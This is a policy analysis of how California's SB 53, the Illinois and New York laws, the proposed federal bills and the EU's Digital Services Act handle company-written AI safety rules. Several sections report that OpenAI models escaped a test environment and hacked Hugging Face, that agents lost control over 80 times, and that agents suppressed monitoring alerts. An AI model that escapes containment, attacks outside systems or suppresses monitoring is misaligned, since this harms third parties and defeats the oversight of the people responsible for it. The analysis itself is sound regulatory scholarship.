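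The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The "Critical" threshold after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Critics asked whether this meant the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

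*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes two ways for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Calvin thought the unreleased model involved in the incident appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a plain reading would support this, since the models had operated independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he added that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and a company could take this to mean that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control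 of a computer's operating system. The incident did not clearly demonstrate that ability.

This difficulty affects only the route to Critical that depends on finding flaws. A critic who relied instead on the models' attack strategy would have to show that the strategy was entirely new and that Hugging Face was well defended, and people could reasonably disagree about both.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that if the models had not crossed the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

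The rating mattered because OpenAI had promised to halt development if a model reached Critical. That promise is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI decides both whether a model is Critical and what standard must be met for development to resume. Read literally, the promise requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards before it resumes, but not to have them working.

The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, the newer of its released models, as High in cybersecurity, and a version of it had taken part in the attack. The models reportedly operated independently for days. Even under OpenAI's reading, the framework calls for protections against misalignment when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where those protections were.

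The attack does not show whether OpenAI omitted those protections or installed them and they failed. The difference would matter to a court because omitting a promised safeguard breaks the framework, but a developer whose safeguard fails may still have followed it.

### Astra and the missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The group's new analysis, reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document from May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier.

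OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these releases assign no tiers and have no sections on the four categories. OpenAI's document sets no tiers for manipulation, so the complaint about tiers applies only to the other three categories, where the promised result seems to be missing.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It had published assessments of the models under its Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. In its statement, the company repeated its account from May of how the two documents relate but did not explain why the tiers were missing.

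The statement suggests that OpenAI could defend itself by saying it does the real assessment under the voluntary framework and uses the legal document only to translate the results. This defence is somewhat persuasive for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the two documents use similar definitions. For example, a reader could infer that a model rated Critical in cybersecurity belongs in the highest cyber tier. But, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI had no result to translate for that risk.

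OpenAI might also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. That would answer the allegation that it failed to make the assessments, but SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its assessments, including those for loss of control. Unless OpenAI published a summary somewhere other than the system cards, this is the most serious of the Midas Project's allegations.

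### Which document binds OpenAI

The legal status of the Preparedness Framework appears to have changed during 2026. In February, before OpenAI had published its separate legal document, Nolan described the framework's commitments as legally binding. By July, Nolan called the same framework voluntary. Both descriptions fit the circumstances at the time. In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the document that SB 53 required, and if it did not count, OpenAI would have needed another one to comply. After May, OpenAI could cite the Frontier Governance Framework instead.

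If so, OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical may have lost its legal force two months before the Hugging Face incident made the promise important. OpenAI would have caused this by publishing a new document, without amending the old one.

OpenAI's answer in the Astra dispute makes the separation between its voluntary Preparedness Framework and its legal document harder to defend. If assessments under the voluntary framework count as compliance with the legal document, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI has made the framework, including the promise to halt, part of its legal obligations. But if the framework has no legal force, its assessments are a poor substitute for the missing tiers. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a company may use a method from a voluntary policy without adopting every promise in it, but it would then have to identify which parts it had used.

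### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, at the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI for information. His department said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

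Bonta may have had a binding agreement to enforce as well as OpenAI's frameworks. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of POLITICO's reporting, says that OpenAI signed the agreement with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement reportedly requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If the summary is accurate, the state helped negotiate at least some of OpenAI's safety obligations.

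California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 and announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both of these laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state could try to use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes both claims but does not mention this argument.

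The two general laws have advantages for the state. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but specifies no other remedy. IBTimes UK reports that Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants the court to prohibit the alleged misconduct and make OpenAI give up any profits from it. He may also avoid the difficult arguments over what OpenAI's frameworks required and whether the danger amounted to a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

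OpenAI's own statements are still central to the case. In the complaint, the California Attorney General uses them in three ways:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports his allegation that the attack was foreseeable.
- OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, which he alleges was misleading.
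- OpenAI had policies for its own conduct, which he alleges it did not follow.

He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He says OpenAI was motivated by growth and rapid development. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint alleges more specifically that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

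OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

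Bonta disputes that last point. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's claim that the full scale of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. If the claim is true, neither the published framework nor the subpoenas have yet given the state the evidence it needs to check OpenAI's conduct.

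Four private advocacy groups have used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings about catastrophic risk from the companies and their leaders. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's penalties.

### Who interprets company-written rules

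OpenAI interpreted its own rules first in each of the three disputes over its frameworks. Its advisory group judged whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, its leadership decides whether a model is Critical, and its spokespeople explained how the two frameworks relate. A court could overrule the company only if the Attorney General brought a case that depended on a framework's meaning.

Such a court might borrow the contract-law principle that judges may read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. The principle discourages people from writing unclear terms and later choosing the meaning that suits them. SB 53 does not specify whether this principle applies to safety frameworks, which are not contracts.

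OpenAI could invoke the opposing principle that the state should not punish anyone under a rule too unclear to give fair warning. That argument is less persuasive from a company that wrote the rule and could have clarified it before releasing a model than from a citizen who has to guess what the legislature meant.

Until a court decides, developers have a reason to write vaguely. OpenAI's promise to assign tiers is precise enough that an outsider could check it by reading three system cards. The definition of Critical is less precise because it depends on phrases such as "of all severity levels", and even OpenAI's accuser admitted that the company might have an answer. A cautious lawyer could conclude that it was a mistake to include the tiers, and replace them with a commitment to consider each risk appropriately.

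This strategy has limits. OpenAI's legal document also has to comply with the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers for the main risks. The company's staff also need a framework to know when to stop a release.

Vague language offers less protection against California's lawsuit, because Bonta can challenge general assurances of safety as misleading even if they break no specific commitment. According to the Associated Press, his complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state needs companies to publish such information, but they may disclose less if they expect it to be cited in a lawsuit.

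Under the kind of prior approval Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, an agency reviewing OpenAI's framework could have asked the company to clarify which severity levels counted and whether a High rating alone required protections against misalignment. OpenAI would then have had to answer before it knew which interpretation would let it release a particular model.

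## New York, Illinois and the proposals for a federal law

Less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, New York and Illinois had enacted laws with the same structure and the same thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this "the same core regulatory template". A failed Utah bill and a draft federal law also used both thresholds. Legislators were by now copying California's statute, so company practice was shaping the law indirectly.

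### New York weakens its bill

New York's legislature passed a stricter first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Most of these provisions resembled those of the vetoed SB 1047.

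Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment, which National Law Review dates to 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. It dropped the ban on dangerous releases, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and made a new office in its Department of Financial Services responsible for supervision. The act takes effect in January 2027.

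Accounts of New York's final thresholds differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives the state's threshold for catastrophic harm as 100 people and mentions the $100 million in computing costs, both of which match the 2025 bill. Davis Wright Tremaine compared Illinois's law with the amended New York act and found that the definitions and thresholds closely matched, so the amendment probably replaced the 2025 figures.

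### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The required contents of a developer's framework, as listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, are nearly the same as California's. As in California, a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

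A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Lawyers disagree about when this duty takes effect. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of the act applies from January 2027 and only the framework and audit duties start later. According to National Law Review, incident reporting, like those duties, starts in 2028.

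Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The new element is an annual independent audit, which every large developer must commission from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

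An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have had an auditor assess whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. It was introduced seven months before SB 53 became law in California. California's legislators had dropped similar audits from SB 53.

### What an auditor can check

Illinois requires an auditor to check whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough to protect the public. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the duty as "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations and the company's internal controls, but even then the auditor checks the company only against the statute and the company's own framework.

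The developer in the earlier example had a threshold of 90% for biological danger and a trial result of 40%. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the trial took place, that the result was 40%, and that the staff named in the framework reviewed it. The auditor could also find that the company had protected its model weights less well than it had promised. But if the company had followed its framework, the auditor would have to report compliance, even if every biologist consulted thought the 90% threshold reckless. The auditor could add that opinion to the report, but the developer could probably ignore it.

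Checking compliance is still valuable. An auditor with access to internal records could have found out whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

There is also a reason to limit audits to compliance. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. If the state asked auditors to judge adequacy without giving them a standard, it would hand a decision about public risk to a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the same panel that his state was still considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest.

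The drawback of auditing compliance is that it gives developers even more reason to make vague promises, because an auditor is more likely than an outsider to notice when a precise promise is broken.

### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

Two more California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, announced a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risk. It also calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text specifies that no developer has to undergo an audit or hire one of the new verification organisations before releasing a model.

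AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 2029, they must register with California's Government Operations Agency before offering or conducting a "covered AI audit". The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope, the same test of compliance as in Illinois. The report must also disclose gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, so a company cannot restrict an audit without the report showing it.

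Auditors may not review systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to please it.

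SB 813 comes closer to addressing adequacy. By 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks as well as a company's compliance. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The company being assessed may pay the organization at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the regulated industry will help decide what counts as a competent assessment.

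CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a series of changes to the bill, mainly to what a company would gain by volunteering. At first, certification would have been a defence against liability for injuries caused by a model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the enacted law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. By removing considerable legal protection, the legislature also removed much of the reason to volunteer. It also dropped the list of risks that certifiers had to address, which had included "malign persuasion".

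Illinois requires a check on compliance, while California allows for a check on risk but does not require one. No state requires an outsider to decide whether a developer's thresholds are strict enough.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 3 June 2026, six days after publishing its compliance framework for SB 53, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It asked for a national framework built on the "emerging consensus" in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also asked for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that works with AI developers, and a wider government plan for national security and public safety.

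This strategy is called "reverse federalism" because the states write the standard and Congress then adopts it. Its attraction is that Congress would adopt rules that states had already tried, although the states had little experience with them by June 2026. SB 53 had been in force for five months, and neither New York's law nor Illinois's had begun to apply. The states' consensus also rests partly on the companies' own practice, and New York had weakened its bill to reach it.

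### The White House against state laws

The Trump administration has mostly tried to stop state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

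In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that the administration considered too burdensome (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's, which covers AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

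The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC has the stronger argument about the executive order, because such an order instructs federal officials, and a state law stays in force until a court strikes it down or a valid federal law displaces it. The commission's claim is harder to dismiss in principle, because federal regulations can override state law if Congress has given an agency the authority to make them, though EPIC denies that Congress has done so here.

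The White House can put political pressure on states without a court's approval. In February 2026, it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The federal bills

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan published an outline of a revised version.

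| | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Trahan's revision (outlined November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Published framework; disclosure of risk assessments before release | Risk-management frameworks, model cards and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Broader incident reporting; disclosure about AI systems that help build new models |
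| Audits | Every six months | Independent audits | Also cover AI systems that help build new models |
| State laws on developers | Frozen for three years | No "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Stricter state laws survive |

The June draft copied SB 53's revenue threshold and its figures for casualties and damage, but was tougher on enforcement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft proposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and licensed auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. However, those auditors, too, would check whether a company complied with its own safety plan.

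Other members of Congress have proposed different approaches. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. This bill departs furthest from the state template, because a public official could overrule the developer's judgment.

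### A ceiling or a floor

Preemption could turn the states' standard into national law while ending their power to improve it. If Illinois learned from its first audits that companies were keeping to very lenient thresholds, it might decide to require auditors to judge whether the thresholds are adequate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably forbid this as a "new substantive obligation", and only Congress could then strengthen the standard. Trahan's revision would make the federal law a minimum standard, so Illinois could add the requirement.

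With a federal floor, somebody must decide whether the state or federal law is more protective, which can be difficult. A state might require faster reports than the federal law but define fewer events as incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of laws it has now.

The June draft's transparency and audit duties, and its freeze on state laws, would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, an unusual safeguard against early judgments becoming permanent. In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states still warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed it, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Just as the draft would have restricted states, Illinois's act bars local governments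 from regulating AI.

### The case for one rule, and the objection that SB 53 is too weak

A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Even Fiefia thinks that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A single disclosure rule would also let the public compare developers directly if it prescribed a common format, which SB 53 does not. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

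The cost argument is weaker. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general. It gives little reason to displace three frontier safety statutes so similar that a developer could mostly comply with all of them by following the strictest.

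Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 is too weak to serve as the federal standard. The statute's lack of audits and minimum safety thresholds strongly supports this view. How much the weakness matters depends on preemption. A federal copy of SB 53 that let states require more would give people in the other states some protection without weakening Illinois's law. If it barred states from requiring more, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The federal bills go further than SB 53 by requiring audits, but a safety group still complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

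### Congress in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and the midterm elections of November 2026 changed their prospects. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A bill that protects stricter state laws now has a good chance in the House. Most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support there, and Trump could still veto the bill.

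At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, this time as a state senator.

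## The earlier case of platform content rules under the Digital Services Act

California, New York and Illinois hold AI developers to safety rules that the developers write themselves. The European Union had already done something similar with the content rules of social networks, marketplaces and app stores. These platforms' terms and conditions ban much lawful content, such as nudity or insults, and users whose posts they removed under such rules used to have little recourse beyond contract law. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It leaves platforms free to ban lawful content, but regulates how they publish and apply their rules and correct mistakes.

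### One removed post

Suppose a woman in Ghent posts a photograph of her mastectomy scar on a large social network. The photograph is legal, but the network's terms ban nudity, so an automated system removes it within minutes.

Before a social network enforces a ban on nudity, Article 14 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires it to publish the rule in clear language and explain how it uses algorithms and human reviewers to enforce it. The network may ban nudity, but it must apply the ban in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

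Fundamental rights ordinarily bind public authorities, so this duty could considerably change the relationship between a company and its users. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle give these rights "indirect horizontal effect", meaning that a court would interpret the contract between platform and user in light of them. The effect depends on courts and regulators tying the article's general wording to established human rights standards. *DSA decoded 7 the small print terms and conditions*, by the law firm Freshfields, says that the Act does not settle what a breach of Article 14 means for the user's contract, though consumer law on unfair terms may fill the gap.

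Article 17 then requires the network to send the woman a statement of reasons. It must tell her:

- what the network did to her post, and where and for how long the restriction applies;
- which facts it relied on, including whether somebody had reported the picture;
- whether it used automated tools;
- which of its rules the picture broke, and why;
- how she can challenge the decision.

She has at least six months to complain to the network free of charge under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of her complaint, so the network can't leave it to software alone. The network must restore the picture if she gives sufficient grounds.

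If the network rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The network pays the body's fees if she wins, and she doesn't have to cover the network's costs if she loses, unless she acted in bad faith. The network must take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. She can also go to court at any point.

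A single wrongly removed picture is unlikely to concern the Commission, but a moderation system that regularly removes pictures of breast cancer patients may create a systemic risk to freedom of expression. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess such risks every year, including how their terms and enforcement contribute to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks and lists changing their terms as one way to do so. This is the closest the Act comes to letting a regulator shape a platform's rules. The Commission can find that a platform has done too little, but the Act gives it no model nudity rule to impose.

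The appeal procedure gives outsiders a role that SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a court could have overruled OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework only if the Attorney General sued. Under the DSA, the woman herself can appeal to an outsider, who may read the nudity rule differently from the network.

### How often appeals succeed

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the companies' own systems. By their own later judgment, then, platforms had misapplied their rules almost 50 million times. The error rate across all moderation decisions is probably lower than 30%, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

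Far fewer users go to outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it considered between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

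Those results depend partly on whether platforms cooperate. YouTube did not give the Appeals Centre the disputed content, so reviewers had to rely on links from users. Reviewers can hardly judge whether a deleted video broke the rules if they cannot see it. YouTube told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data.

### Company rules behind almost every removal

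Platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In August 2026 it contained 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms for the preceding six months, and 42% of the decisions were fully automated.

In nearly all of these statements, platforms cite their own terms rather than the law. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements that very large platforms submitted between 19 and 28 November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their terms and 0.2% on illegality. Google Shopping submitted more than half of the sample, so product listings weigh heavily in that average. But *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of social media, also found that almost every platform based more than 99% of its decisions on its terms, and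 the Commission reports a share of 99% for the first half of 2025.

The 99% of removed material reported as breaching platforms' terms may include illegal content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million statements from eight social networks between July and December 2025, along with the companies' separate transparency reports. LinkedIn and Pinterest said that when content breaks both the law and their policies, they report it as a breach of their terms. Only Snapchat systematically used the database field for marking such overlaps, in 28.9% of cases.

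X did the opposite. All of the about 220,000 statements it submitted cited illegality, but its transparency report listed 20.9 million actions it had taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms. Anyone who read only the database would think that X never enforced its own rules.

Companies cite their own terms for almost every removal, even when the law also prohibits the content. This is understandable, because laws on speech differ between member states, while a single contractual rule works across the whole Union. A platform that calls a post illegal also has to name and explain the legal ground.

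The statements also reveal little about which rule a platform applied. Each platform must choose one of 17 categories, and the most common choice in August 2026 was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that this category overlaps with more specific ones, since its optional subcategories include nudity and age restrictions. Every breach of a specific prohibition in a platform's terms is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can accurately choose the vaguer category. The paper mistakenly treats the 99.8% figure as the share of statements in this category, when it measures how often platforms cited their terms at all. Its criticism of the categories still holds, because it rests on the database's published format.

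*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform, and only five used an optional field to state that the platform did not consider the content illegal. The sample is small, but it shows that even with optional fields, a platform can complete the form without saying whether a post broke the law or only the company's own rules.

Companies' entries are therefore hard to compare even though they must all use the same format. Developers' risk summaries under SB 53 will probably be even harder to compare, because they have no required common format.

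### The disinformation code

Article 45 encourages companies to write voluntary codes of conduct for particular risks. The best-known code covers disinformation and predates the Act. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version in 2018. An advisory group of media organisations, researchers and fact-checkers criticised it at the time for having no measurable objectives.

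The Commission later issued guidance on strengthening the code, and 34 signatories agreed to a new version in June 2022. It contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and each company could choose which commitments to accept. Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the text as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. Recognition gave the commitments more legal weight, because the yearly independent audits of the largest platforms now cover them. But the audits cover only the commitments a company still subscribes to, and in January 2025 Google had told the Commission that it would withdraw from those on fact-checking before the code acquired its new status. Google said it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, arguing that the practice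 was neither appropriate nor effective for its services.

Google's timing shows a weakness in turning voluntary promises into law. Companies know when the change is coming and can drop the promises they don't want an auditor to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic achieved a similar result under SB 53 by writing separate compliance documents. Google may still have been right about fact-checking, and a code that forced every signatory to keep every promise might have attracted fewer companies.

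Leaving a code carries some legal risk. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, regulators may consider an unexplained refusal to join when deciding whether a very large platform has broken its duties. The recitals also state that a platform is not presumed to comply just because it has joined a code. Signatories of the general-purpose AI Code are in a somewhat better position, because the AI Act expressly lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

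### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for what X's content rules allowed.

In October 2025 the Commission also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) advises companies to treat accessible reporting and robust appeals as core obligations.

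Auditors have sometimes gone further than the Illinois audit law would require. Pornhub again declined to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive visitors to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). FTI was able to judge whether Pornhub's protection was good enough because the DSA itself requires platforms to protect minors. The Commission had also published guidelines on the subject in July 2025. The finding did not make Pornhub change its policy.

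The most serious test so far involves Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on the platform. X had published three annual risk reports by then, one of which classified the spread of such images as a "low risk item", and none of which assessed Grok.

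Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a "related system", a term in Article 34, and that X should have assessed it either way. X could leave Grok out of its assessment because Article 34, like SB 53, relies on the company to describe its own risks first. The Commission can correct such an omission, but its investigation was still open in early December 2026, about a year after the images began to appear.

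### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first chatbot to receive this status. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, nearly three times the threshold for designation, and the figure had since risen to about 159 million.

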